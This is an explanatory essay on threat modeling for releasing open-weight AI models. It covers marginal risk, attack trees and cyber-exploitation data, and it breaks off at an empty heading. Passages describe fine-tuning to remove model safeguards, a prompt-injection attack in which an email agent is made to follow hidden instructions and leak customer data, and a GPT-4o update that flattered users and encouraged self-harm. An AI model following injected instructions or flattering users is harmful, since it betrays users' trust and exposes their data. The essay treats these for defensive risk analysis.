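# Security Threat Modeling in Decisions to Release Open-Weight AI Models

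## Releasing model weights and the idea of a threat model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are numbers the model acquires during training, and a large language model has billions of them. A computer needs only the weights and a short program specifying the arithmetic to turn a prompt into an answer, so anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Companies that have published weights include OpenAI and Amazon in the United States and Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Their models are general-purpose systems, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The same model can draft a letter, repair a program and explain a point of biology.

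Such models are often called "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with what a programmer needs to rebuild it, whereas most published frontier models are released without their training data and training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The missing parts matter little for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model.

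The usual alternative to publishing weights is to offer access through a service. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send prompts through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Because every request passes through the developer's system, the developer can filter prompts and outputs, close the account of a customer who asks for help with fraud, replace the model overnight or switch it off. Intermediate arrangements include release to approved applicants. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places all these options on a spectrum and locates the important break at the point where the public can download the weights. Beyond that point, the developer has none of the controls that a service provides.

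### Five properties of open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones.

The first effect of releasing weights is broader access, since licence limits on who can use a model are hard to enforce. In March 2023, copies of Meta's first LLaMA model, intended for approved researchers, spread across the internet. Some people still lack the skill or hardware to use open models. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest ones need so much computing power to run and retrain that the added misuse risk lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. This argument is stronger for retraining than for plain use, because hosting companies rent out access to open models cheaply. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security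 Institute (AISI), estimates that one long test run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) would cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Open models are also easier to customize. Anyone with the weights can compress a model to fit a smaller machine or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. A hospital can adapt a model to its records, and another user can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make the work burdensome. Filters outside the model offer even less protection, since the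 user can leave them out. Closed models can be vulnerable too, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but those companies decide which changes to allow.

The third property is local use. A bank or a clinic can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer. Local use also hides misuse from the developer.

Fourth, the developer cannot rescind access. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If a comparable fault had turned up in that model, the company could have stopped offering the file but could not have reached the copies already on other people's machines. People were downloading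 the model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The last property is that, by default, the developer cannot monitor or moderate what people do with a downloaded model. Kapoor and colleagues allow for a partial exception, since companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they run, and a developer might arrange some monitoring with them. Such monitoring would not cover models that people run locally.

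The properties that worry security specialists are also the reasons for publishing weights. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, small firms can build on it without permission, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. AISI, whose researchers depend on access to weights for some of their safety work, adds that an open model gives users a stable base that no provider can change or withdraw. The permanence of a release therefore also benefits honest users, and it does not by itself show that any particular release is a mistake.

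### Why release is a one-time decision

A company that offers a model as a service can launch it on incomplete evidence, watch how customers use it, and correct it when problems appear, although its errors may do harm in the meantime. With open weights, a correction never reaches everyone. The developer can publish a repaired version, but as Tse and colleagues note, the repair works only where downstream users choose to adopt it, and users who want the faulty version can keep it. Tse and colleagues also call open release one-directional, because the owner of a closed model can still release its weights later, but nobody can withdraw them once they are public.

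A developer therefore has to gather before release the evidence that a service provider could gather afterwards. Some of it can come from staged deployment, in which the developer first offers the model through a restricted service and watches for unexpected uses. Casper and colleagues list this method among those that need more research. But customers who know that a company can monitor them may behave differently from people running their own copy. An attacker may also fine-tune the model, connect it to other software, and still be using it years later with tools that did not exist at release. The developer has to account for these changes, which is why OpenAI tested versions of gpt-oss that it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm.

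This judgement requires tests of what a model can do, but those tests are not enough. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model's score on a biology exam is hard to interpret without some idea of who would use that knowledge, what else they would need and who might stop them. Zhang proposes combining such tests with computer security methods that start by considering the attacker.

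### Threat modeling in software

In security engineering, threat modeling is a structured way of working out how someone could attack a system, preferably before it is built. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system to identify security and privacy concerns. The representation is often just a diagram on a whiteboard. Most current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant, refined between 2006 and 2014.

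In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) mentions a sign-up process that collects pictures of customers' identity documents, which can illustrate all four questions. To answer the first, "What are we working on?", the team would sketch how the customer photographs a card, the picture travels to the company's server, an employee looks at it, and the server stores it. The sketch matters because people on the same project often have different systems in mind.

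The next question is "What can go wrong?" A thief might break into the system that stores the pictures, an employee might copy them, or a fraudster might submit someone else's card. Shostack keeps the wording plain so that both executives and programmers can answer. Engineers who want more structure can use a checklist such as STRIDE, which names six common types of attack, including impersonation and tampering with data.

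The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four standard kinds of answer. The team can mitigate a threat, for instance by encrypting the pictures; transfer it, by paying a specialist firm to check identities; accept it; or eliminate it, by removing the feature. In Shostack's example, the team removes the feature because protecting pictures that the company will never look at again costs more than they are worth. To answer "Did we do a good job?", the team checks whether the sketch matches the finished system and whether every threat has a response. Over a longer period, it can also check whether outside testers and incident reports reveal fewer problems than before.

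Shostack calls threat modeling the "measure twice, cut once" of cybersecurity and compares late changes to breaking up poured concrete. Late changes to ordinary software are expensive, but a company can nearly always ship a patch. Once weights are published, the developer can't recall or change the copies others have downloaded. Most answers to the third question therefore have to come before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, holding the weights back, or giving defenders time to prepare. The fourth question is also harder to answer, because a developer without usage records learns of its errors only when somebody else notices the harm.

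### Threats to a system and threats from its users

The term "threat model" has two meanings in writing about AI that are easily confused. The older meaning concerns attacks on a system that somebody is building. A company with a sign-up page, for example, wants to protect its server and its customers' data. An AI company may likewise ask how an outsider could attack its AI system by stealing the weights, corrupting the training data or tricking the chatbot into revealing private records.

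Publishing a model's weights raises a different worry, that people might use the model to harm others. The target could be a stranger's bank account, a hospital's network or the public at large, and the model is one of the attacker's tools. Software threat modeling already considers misuse to a limited extent. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* recommends asking whether someone could use a product in an unintended way. Kapoor and colleagues focused entirely on misuse when they adapted threat modeling from computer security into a six-step framework for open models. A threat model for a release is a structured statement of who might cause a harm, how, with what resources and against what defences.

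The company with the sign-up page owns the system under attack and can redesign it. A model developer doesn't own the bank or hospital that someone might use its model to attack, so many of the defences in its threat model belong to other organisations, and it has to estimate how good they are.

Removing a model's safeguards involves both kinds of threat, because it is an attack on the model and also a step towards harming someone else. An attacker targeting a closed model has to get past a company that may be monitoring its use, whereas an attacker with an open model can work on a private copy for as long as necessary and share the modified model with people who could not have removed the safeguards themselves.

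### Marginal risk and uplift

Two further terms describe how much difference a model makes. Uplift is how much better an actor performs with the model than without it. In an invented example, if 20 of 100 novices completed a task with a search engine alone, and 30 of a similar 100 completed it with a search engine and a model, the uplift would be ten percentage points. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools, closed models and earlier open models already make possible. In principle, it is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it.

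A model may give a novice real uplift over a search engine yet add almost nothing to the danger society faces, because an equally capable open model is already in circulation. Existing defences can also limit the added danger, since a filter that catches fraudulent emails may catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. Estimates of the added danger therefore depend on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues note that open language models can supply accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so does the internet, and researchers who leave out that comparison can reach opposite conclusions from the same fact. They also warn against treating a closed release as a safe baseline, because the safeguards on closed models sometimes fail. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which reviewed the question for the White House in 2024, wrote in *Risks and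 Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult even with perfect forecasts of model performance.

### The gap between open and closed models in late 2026

Closed models are part of the baseline, and the best open models are now only months behind them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind. An average is more informative than the lag on a single date, because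 the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. In 2024, companies and advocacy groups had given NTIA estimates ranging from about six months to a year and a half.

The general figure can be misleading for a particular kind of misuse. In tests of hacking ability, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and closed models almost seven months older on long attacks against simulated networks. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives its estimate for the later GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at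 Anthropic (2026), compares the same model's ability to build complete cyberattacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

These estimates have errors in both directions. Laboratories may hold stronger models that they have not released, as Raschka observes, which would make the true gap longer. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and a determined attacker might get somewhat more from them. Even so, a gap of a few months is short enough to affect a threat model, because defenders have only about that long to prepare for abilities that closed models already show. A developer may also reason that a rival will soon publish an equally capable model, so its own release would only bring the danger forward by some months. The strength of that argument depends on whether the rival will publish and on what defenders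 could do with the extra months.

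## What a specified threat must state

A few extra months of preparation help more against some kinds of misuse than others. Software companies can use the time to fix their products, whereas a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image gains little from it. An analyst therefore has to assess the danger of an open release separately for each kind of misuse, as in the six-step framework of Kapoor and colleagues.

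A dispute over biological risk shows why Kapoor and colleagues wanted a fixed procedure. They recount that in October 2023, Gopal and colleagues at MIT reported that open language models could give a malicious user information relevant to making pandemic pathogens, and advised policymakers to stop model weights from spreading. The MIT team had not compared the models with the internet. Later studies by RAND, a policy institute, and OpenAI made that comparison, and in both, people with a language model did not do significantly better than people with only the internet. The studies used the models of that time, so they are weak evidence about later ones.

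### The six steps

Spear phishing, or sending fraudulent emails tailored to one recipient, can illustrate the procedure. The analyst starts with threat identification, stating who would send such emails and how a model would help them. The next two steps, existing risk and existing defences, describe the world without open models. The analyst estimates how much damage these emails already do, then assesses how well current protections work. For instance, email providers scan messages and senders' network traffic, and operating systems warn users about malicious downloads.

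The analyst then turns to marginal risk and looks for evidence that open models let senders do something new or get past those protections. The next step is to assess how easy it is to defend against the added risk, since email companies can improve their filters, perhaps with the same models. The analysis ends with its uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast the cost of running a model will fall. The order matters because the analyst can't measure the added risk without first describing the existing risk and defences.

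### Naming the misuse, the method and the people

To specify a threat, an analyst states the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources. The word "disinformation" gives only the kind of misuse. Musser (2023), in a study that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, described a more specific threat, in which propagandists would use language models to produce posts more cheaply. Once the method is stated, a reader can ask whether writing is the expensive part of a propaganda campaign. Kapoor and colleagues think it probably isn't, because propagandists also have to maintain accounts and avoid moderators.

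A specified threat must state who the attackers are, because the same model helps some attackers more than others. Hazell (2023) considers people with little skill who plan a spear phishing campaign and have a model write the emails. His analysis would not apply to an intelligence service, which can already hire fluent writers. Similarly, well-equipped hacking groups automated much of their search for software flaws long before language models existed, so a model that automates this search helps them less than it helps a lone hacker.

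### Why "cybersecurity risk" is too broad

Researchers often group several cybersecurity risks of open models together. For example, Kapoor and colleagues say that finding vulnerabilities and writing malware need separate analyses. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break in or cause damage. Malware is a program written to do harm, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

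A model that finds vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders, because a company can repair the flaws it finds in its own product, but a model that writes ransomware offers defenders much less. The protections also differ, since software makers patch vulnerabilities while antivirus companies look for malware on their customers' machines. A model might also write competent malware without being able to find a new flaw in a well-tested program, so each ability needs its own evidence.

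The threats are easy to confuse, even for people who warn against confusing them. Kapoor and colleagues' analysis of vulnerability detection lists VirusTotal among the defences, but VirusTotal is a defence against malware, a Google service that uses language models to explain what a suspicious file does.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists deceptive messages, malware development, vulnerability discovery and evading detection as separate threats. Its main test evidence is that DeepSeek-R1, an open model, scored over 90% on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge about attacks. This suggests that the model knows a lot about them, but a developer could not use the score to decide which of the four threats had grown, or for whom.

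### Seven studies measured against the framework

Kapoor and colleagues identified seven kinds of misuse that researchers associate with open models and chose one study of each. For each study, they marked each of the six steps as clear, partial or absent. Six of the seven studies were incomplete.

The exception was a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff. They identified those involved as hobbyist groups and forums, and estimated that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the material on such forums. They described existing laws and platforms' methods of recognising known images. As evidence of marginal risk, they cited the fact that most of the generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, and argued that a surge of it would burden moderators and police searching for real children. They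 also examined possible new defences and their shortcomings, and noted remaining uncertainties, including the legal status of generated images.

Researchers handled threat identification best. Only Seger and colleagues (2023), who covered many risks of open release, were weak on it. On cybersecurity, they described malware creation in very broad terms and named no clear attackers. The larger gaps were in the later steps. Kapoor and colleagues judged that four studies, on phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biology, contained no evidence of marginal risk. Gopal and colleagues, for example, clearly described untrained people obtaining and creating dangerous pathogens, but they did not analyse how such a person might proceed without a model or consider existing defences such as controls on buying raw materials.

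Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. They conclude only that these studies do not, on their own, demonstrate that open models increase the risk to society. The gaps do not show that the risk is small either, because a study that never compared a model with a search engine leaves open whether the model adds risk. The tally of six in seven is also weak evidence about the literature as a whole, because Kapoor and colleagues picked one study per topic and judged it by criteria that its authors had not set out to meet.

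### Two worked examples

Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. The table summarizes their analyses, which describe the situation in February 2024.

| Step | Automated vulnerability detection | Digitally altered intimate images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Individual hackers, small groups or state-sponsored attackers use tools to find flaws in software | Individuals or online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures |
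| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and need one usable flaw where defenders must deal with all of them | People have long used Photoshop and face-swapping; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
| Existing defences | Defenders search their own code, layer their protections and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals, but the software is widespread |
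| Marginal risk | The authors knew of no attackers who had automated the search with open models | Users can tailor an open model to a specific person and pass it to non-experts; real cases have caused clear harm |
| Ease of defence | Models can strengthen existing testing tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems | Image models run on a phone or laptop, so containing them is not feasible; sites can still act against tailored models and images |
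| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them; the balance with attackers does not change dramatically | Models already released stay in use, and abuse can move to small or encrypted platforms |
| Verdict | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Much of the difference between the two cases comes from what potential victims can do with the same technology. A software company can run a vulnerability finder on its code before an attacker does, but the person in a fake image has no comparable use for an image generator. Irrevocability does not explain the difference, because the developer cannot recall the model in either case.

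The two threats also differ in what a closed service can prevent. A company that offers image generation as a service can refuse to make sexual pictures of real people, while users of an open model can easily get round such a restriction. With vulnerabilities, the company often cannot tell whom to refuse, because security staff and attackers ask the same question about the same code. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently disclosed flaw. Both models identified the problem, and the request itself was not misuse. Opening the weights adds less risk if a closed service would already help the attacker.

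### The vulnerability verdict in 2026

The low rating for vulnerability detection depended on its assumptions, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that the risk could grow if those changed. Models have since become very good at finding flaws. Organisations register publicly known vulnerabilities as numbered entries called CVEs. By 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while another tracker recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws. Forecasters cited in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also point to changes in how organisations report them.

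Attackers have used only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities that people have found with AI. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, reports confirmed attacks using 14 of the 1,061 it traced, or 1.3%. For all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, the ratio of newly exploited to newly published was 1.4%, down from 2.7% in late 2023.

A falling percentage doesn't show that people are safer, because a surge in minor flaws also lowers it. Victims are affected by how many flaws attackers exploit and how much time there is to patch them. Garrity found 495 newly exploited flaws in those six months, 10% more than in the previous six. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, similar to the number in 2024 and 2025. Garrity concludes that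 the effect so far has been real but modest, and adds that evidence of attacks often surfaces months late.

Google's threat researchers measured a steeper rise, from an average of 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Google's total includes flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, and it covers two more months than VulnCheck's. VulnCheck's total is several times larger and includes many flaws in website software such as WordPress plugins.

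The Google researchers found less growth in zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. These rose from eight a month to eleven. Most of the overall increase in exploited flaws came from ones that were already public. Greig (2026), in *Google*, recounts one case from their report, in which an autonomous AI agent run by a security company found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more had joined within a week. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and quickly turn them into working attacks. Kapoor and colleagues had rated the threat from the discovery of unknown flaws. The exploitation of published flaws is a different threat and needs its own analysis, centered on the speed of patching.

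#### How quickly defenders fix what they find

Defenders have had better access to the best tools, as Kapoor and colleagues assumed, partly because Anthropic limited its closed model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that it considered the most important defenders, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software for flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos found. They also describe a run of outages in November, including at Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggests that hurried patches are breaking systems.

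Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in such software. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. The company and its partners had reported 5,087 of these to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 629. In May, according to an earlier version of the count quoted by Openwall (2026), they had reported 1,596 and the maintainers had fixed 97. The share of reported flaws that were fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known fix tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

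Not every one of those is a real danger. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 reports without an independent check and says they may contain false positives. VulnCheck is sceptical of the programme's accuracy. In September it found only 202 fixed entries in Anthropic's public ledger, fewer than the entries marked as withdrawn or duplicate. It also cited the software project curl, where only one of five reported findings was confirmed as a vulnerability. Defenders also lose time reading false reports, and Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits the pace. Once a fix is published, it protects only the users who install it.

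#### What open models contributed

Almost all of this evidence concerns closed models. Anthropic's findings came from its own Claude models, and Garrity's tally does not show which flaws people found with open ones. The best-documented attacker also used closed models. Lawfare describes a single hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. According to a Fortune story quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google did not think the attacker had used Gemini, but that does not establish whether the model was open or closed.

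Open models have nonetheless advanced since 2024. Before Kimi K3's release, Lawfare judged that open models could not run complete campaigns unaided but were speeding up expert users' attacks and searches for flaws. British and American government testers examined K3 in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work in the tests. Moonshot has since published the model's weights.

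The lack of documented attacks with open models is weak evidence of safety, because someone running a model on a private machine leaves no record with the model's developer. Epoch AI (2026) cautions that public counts of flaws also omit those that people have discovered but not disclosed, and an attacker who finds a flaw has a strong reason to keep it secret.

No published evidence contradicts the low rating for open models as a description of harm so far, but the reasoning behind it has weakened. In 2024 it was plausible that defenders with better tools would stay ahead of attackers. In 2026 defenders often find flaws first but take months to fix them. AISI measured a lag of only a few months for open models, so many of those flaws may still be unpatched when an open model can find them. A developer assessing a release today would have to show that patches will arrive within that lag, which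 Kapoor and colleagues did not need to do.

### Benefits outside the framework

Even a complete analysis of this kind is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions because it has no way to weigh the marginal benefits of openness against the marginal risk. It also leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model. The framework does count a model's usefulness to defenders, because that makes the added risk easier to counter, but it omits other benefits, such as a clinic's ability to keep patient records on its own machines.

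Adding benefits would require evidence that was scarce in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to encourage innovation, support research and spread power more widely, but they say the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. They ask competition regulators to measure whether open models give customers more choice and lower prices, because many of those benefits depend on it.

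The framework also covers only kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of, and it does not create the cooperation that some defences need. To reduce fake intimate images, for example, developers of open models would have to work with social media companies and CivitAI, a site where users share customized image models.

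## Attack trees and other ways to break an attack into steps

Kapoor and colleagues' framework begins with a statement of who would cause a harm and how, but gives no method for breaking the attack into steps. Security engineers have several such methods, and one of the best known is the attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) explained the method to programmers with the example of a burglar and a safe.

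### Opening a safe

The root of Schneier's tree is the goal of opening the safe, and four branches lead to it. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. A branch can be a smaller goal with branches of its own. To learn the combination, for example, the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner, perhaps by bribery, threats or eavesdropping.

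Most nodes in this tree are OR nodes, where any one branch is enough. Eavesdropping is an AND node, where the attacker needs every branch. The attacker has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

The analyst then gives a value to each of the lowest points, called leaves, and works upward. In the simplest version, each leaf is either possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if at least one of its branches is, and an AND node only if all of them are. With Schneier's illustrative values, the only possible attacks on the safe are cutting it open and bribing the owner.

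The analyst can learn more by assigning a cost to each step. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, since the attacker needs only one, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches, since the attacker has to pay for all of them. For example, if listening in cost $30,000 and steering the conversation cost $40,000 (both figures are invented), eavesdropping, which requires both, would cost $70,000. An owner whose safe holds $100,000 can ignore any attack that costs more than that.

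An analyst can also combine values, for instance to find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. In Schneier's example, this is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Suppose that person gets a raise, and a successful bribe now costs $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the attacker can presumably hire thugs to make threats instead.

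Schneier's second tree showed ways to read an email encrypted with a program called PGP. Users of PGP argued about how long their encryption keys should be, but an attacker could much more easily record what they typed. Longer keys therefore did almost nothing for their security. Similarly, an AI model's help with one step of an attack matters little if attackers have an easier way around that step or get stuck at another.

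To build a tree, the analyst lists the attacker's possible goals, starts a separate tree for each, and adds every attack they can think of. Other people then look for missing branches, a process that Schneier says may take several months. A finished tree can become a branch of a larger one, so an analyst can use a specialist's tree for the safe without knowing anything about locks. But nobody can be sure that a tree is complete, and the cheapest attack may be on a missing branch.

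### Multiplying probabilities

Schneier mentions the probability of success as another value an analyst could use, but he gives no rule for combining probabilities. For an AND node with two steps, the general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the steps are independent, the analyst can multiply their probabilities, so two steps that each succeed half the time both succeed a quarter of the time. But the steps in an attack are often not independent. If both depend on the same skill, everyone who completes the first may also complete the second. The chance of completing both is then a half, and multiplying would give only half the true probability.

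When an attacker could use any of several methods to complete a step, the probability of success depends on how many they can try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) distinguishes an attacker who can try every method from one who has to choose one. If there are two independent methods that each work half the time, the first attacker succeeds 75% of the time (P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)) and the second 50%.

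### Kill chains, ATT&CK and event trees

A kill chain lists the stages of an attack in order. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin devised the standard version for computer intrusions. Its seven stages are reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. A defender who blocks any stage stops that attack. A kill chain describes a single attack, whereas an attack tree shows different ways of reaching the same goal.

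MITRE ATT&CK, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains, is a catalogue of techniques that attackers have been seen to use. It groups them by purpose, or tactic, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and taking data out. Murray and colleagues worked with a version that has 14 tactics. They point out that attackers may skip some, repeat others and change the order, so an analyst can use the catalogue to put together an attack, but it does not describe any particular one. Zhang notes that both the kill chain and ATT&CK are built from behaviour that has already been observed. A developer about to publish a model also has to consider attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

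Event trees come from the study of industrial accidents. The analyst starts with an initial event, such as a nuclear reactor losing its coolant, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on the events before it. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes through AND and OR gates, much as an attack tree does. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use both event trees and fault trees on a large scale.

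Fault trees and event trees describe equipment failures and operator mistakes, while the branches of an attack tree are options an attacker chooses among. Engineers can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump fails, but an attacker's choice of method depends on what the defenders have done.

### A tree for an AI agent

An attack tree is easiest to draw for a system whose parts the analyst knows. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses attack trees to assess AI agents, systems in which a language model operates software tools by itself. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and remember earlier sessions. In the hypothetical scenario, a developer who runs a booking business alone lets the agent answer customers' emails.

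The analysts first map the agent's connections and data stores. They then ask the owner how bad it would be if someone stole, altered or blocked each asset. Each serious outcome becomes the root of a tree. Below the root are the objectives an attacker has to achieve, then general techniques, then the specific places in this system where a technique could work.

The root of one tree is the theft of customers' personal data by another customer. The attacker has to achieve two objectives: make the agent follow instructions hidden in an email, and get the data out of the system. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of each route to an objective as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the existing protections. They give each objective the rating of its easiest route, because the attacker will take that one. They give the whole attack the rating of its harder objective,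 because the attacker has to achieve both.

With the default settings, the theft scores 9, the highest possible risk. Isolating the agent's commands from the network blocks one way of sending data out, but the score stays at 9 because the agent can still send messages. Limiting whom the agent can email and cleaning its replies closes the remaining routes and lowers the score to 3, a moderate risk. The first objective remains easy with all of these settings, since reading customers' emails is the agent's job. The tree is therefore a reason for the owner to focus on what the agent can do after someone has tricked it.

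Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on expert judgement and that a tree contains only the attacks its makers know about. They also warn that taking the single easiest route may understate the risk when several moderately easy routes exist. Taking the hardest objective can overstate the risk. If two independent objectives each succeed half the time, this rule gives a rating of one half, although an attacker would achieve both only a quarter of the time. The ratings are good enough to compare protections within one system, but they are not probabilities of an attack.

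### Why misuse analyses mostly use chains

MATRA deals with attacks on an AI system. When the concern is that people will use a model to attack somebody else, the analyst usually doesn't know the target's layout. Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, considered but rejected attack trees for this purpose. They would have had to pick one computer network to represent thousands of different ones, and data about any specific kind of network is scarce. A detailed tree would also have needed more expert estimates than they could collect. They built their models from ATT&CK's broader tactics instead.

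A developer of an open-weight model has these problems too, and doesn't know what tools or further training an attacker will add. Much of the published work on misuse uses simpler structures. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, models criminal attacks on large corporations as a six-part chain, from the number of attackers to the economic damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides biological misuse into numbered stages and examines which of them AI will begin to make easier. Meta's framework for its own models has a table of outcomes and the scenarios that could produce them.

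Chains take less work to build because they leave out alternatives, but this is also their main weakness. In Schneier's example, an analyst who had considered only bribery would have thought the raise added $60,000 of protection, because a chain doesn't show that an attacker would switch to threats.

Nuclear safety methods do not transfer easily either. Jackson and colleagues explain that these methods assume an analyst can list the ways a system might fail, which is unrealistic for a general-purpose model used in open-ended settings. They describe an adaptation by Wisakanto and colleagues that traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, working forward from the abilities and backward from the possible harms. It estimates risk in broad bands and records the assumptions behind them, because there is no history of failures from which to calculate exact probabilities. The European Union's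 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

### Putting numbers on the steps

Murray and colleagues made one of the most detailed public attempts to quantify AI misuse. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the expected damage per year as

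number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

Small changes in the factors compound in such a formula, as do errors in estimating them. If a model raised each of the four factors by 20%, the expected damage would roughly double.

To calculate the probability of success, they selected the ATT&CK tactics that each attack requires and estimated the chance of completing each one, given success at the one before. In their models, a failure at any step ends the attack, so an attacker who reaches a step has completed all the earlier ones. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, even if the steps are not independent.

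#### Where the estimates came from

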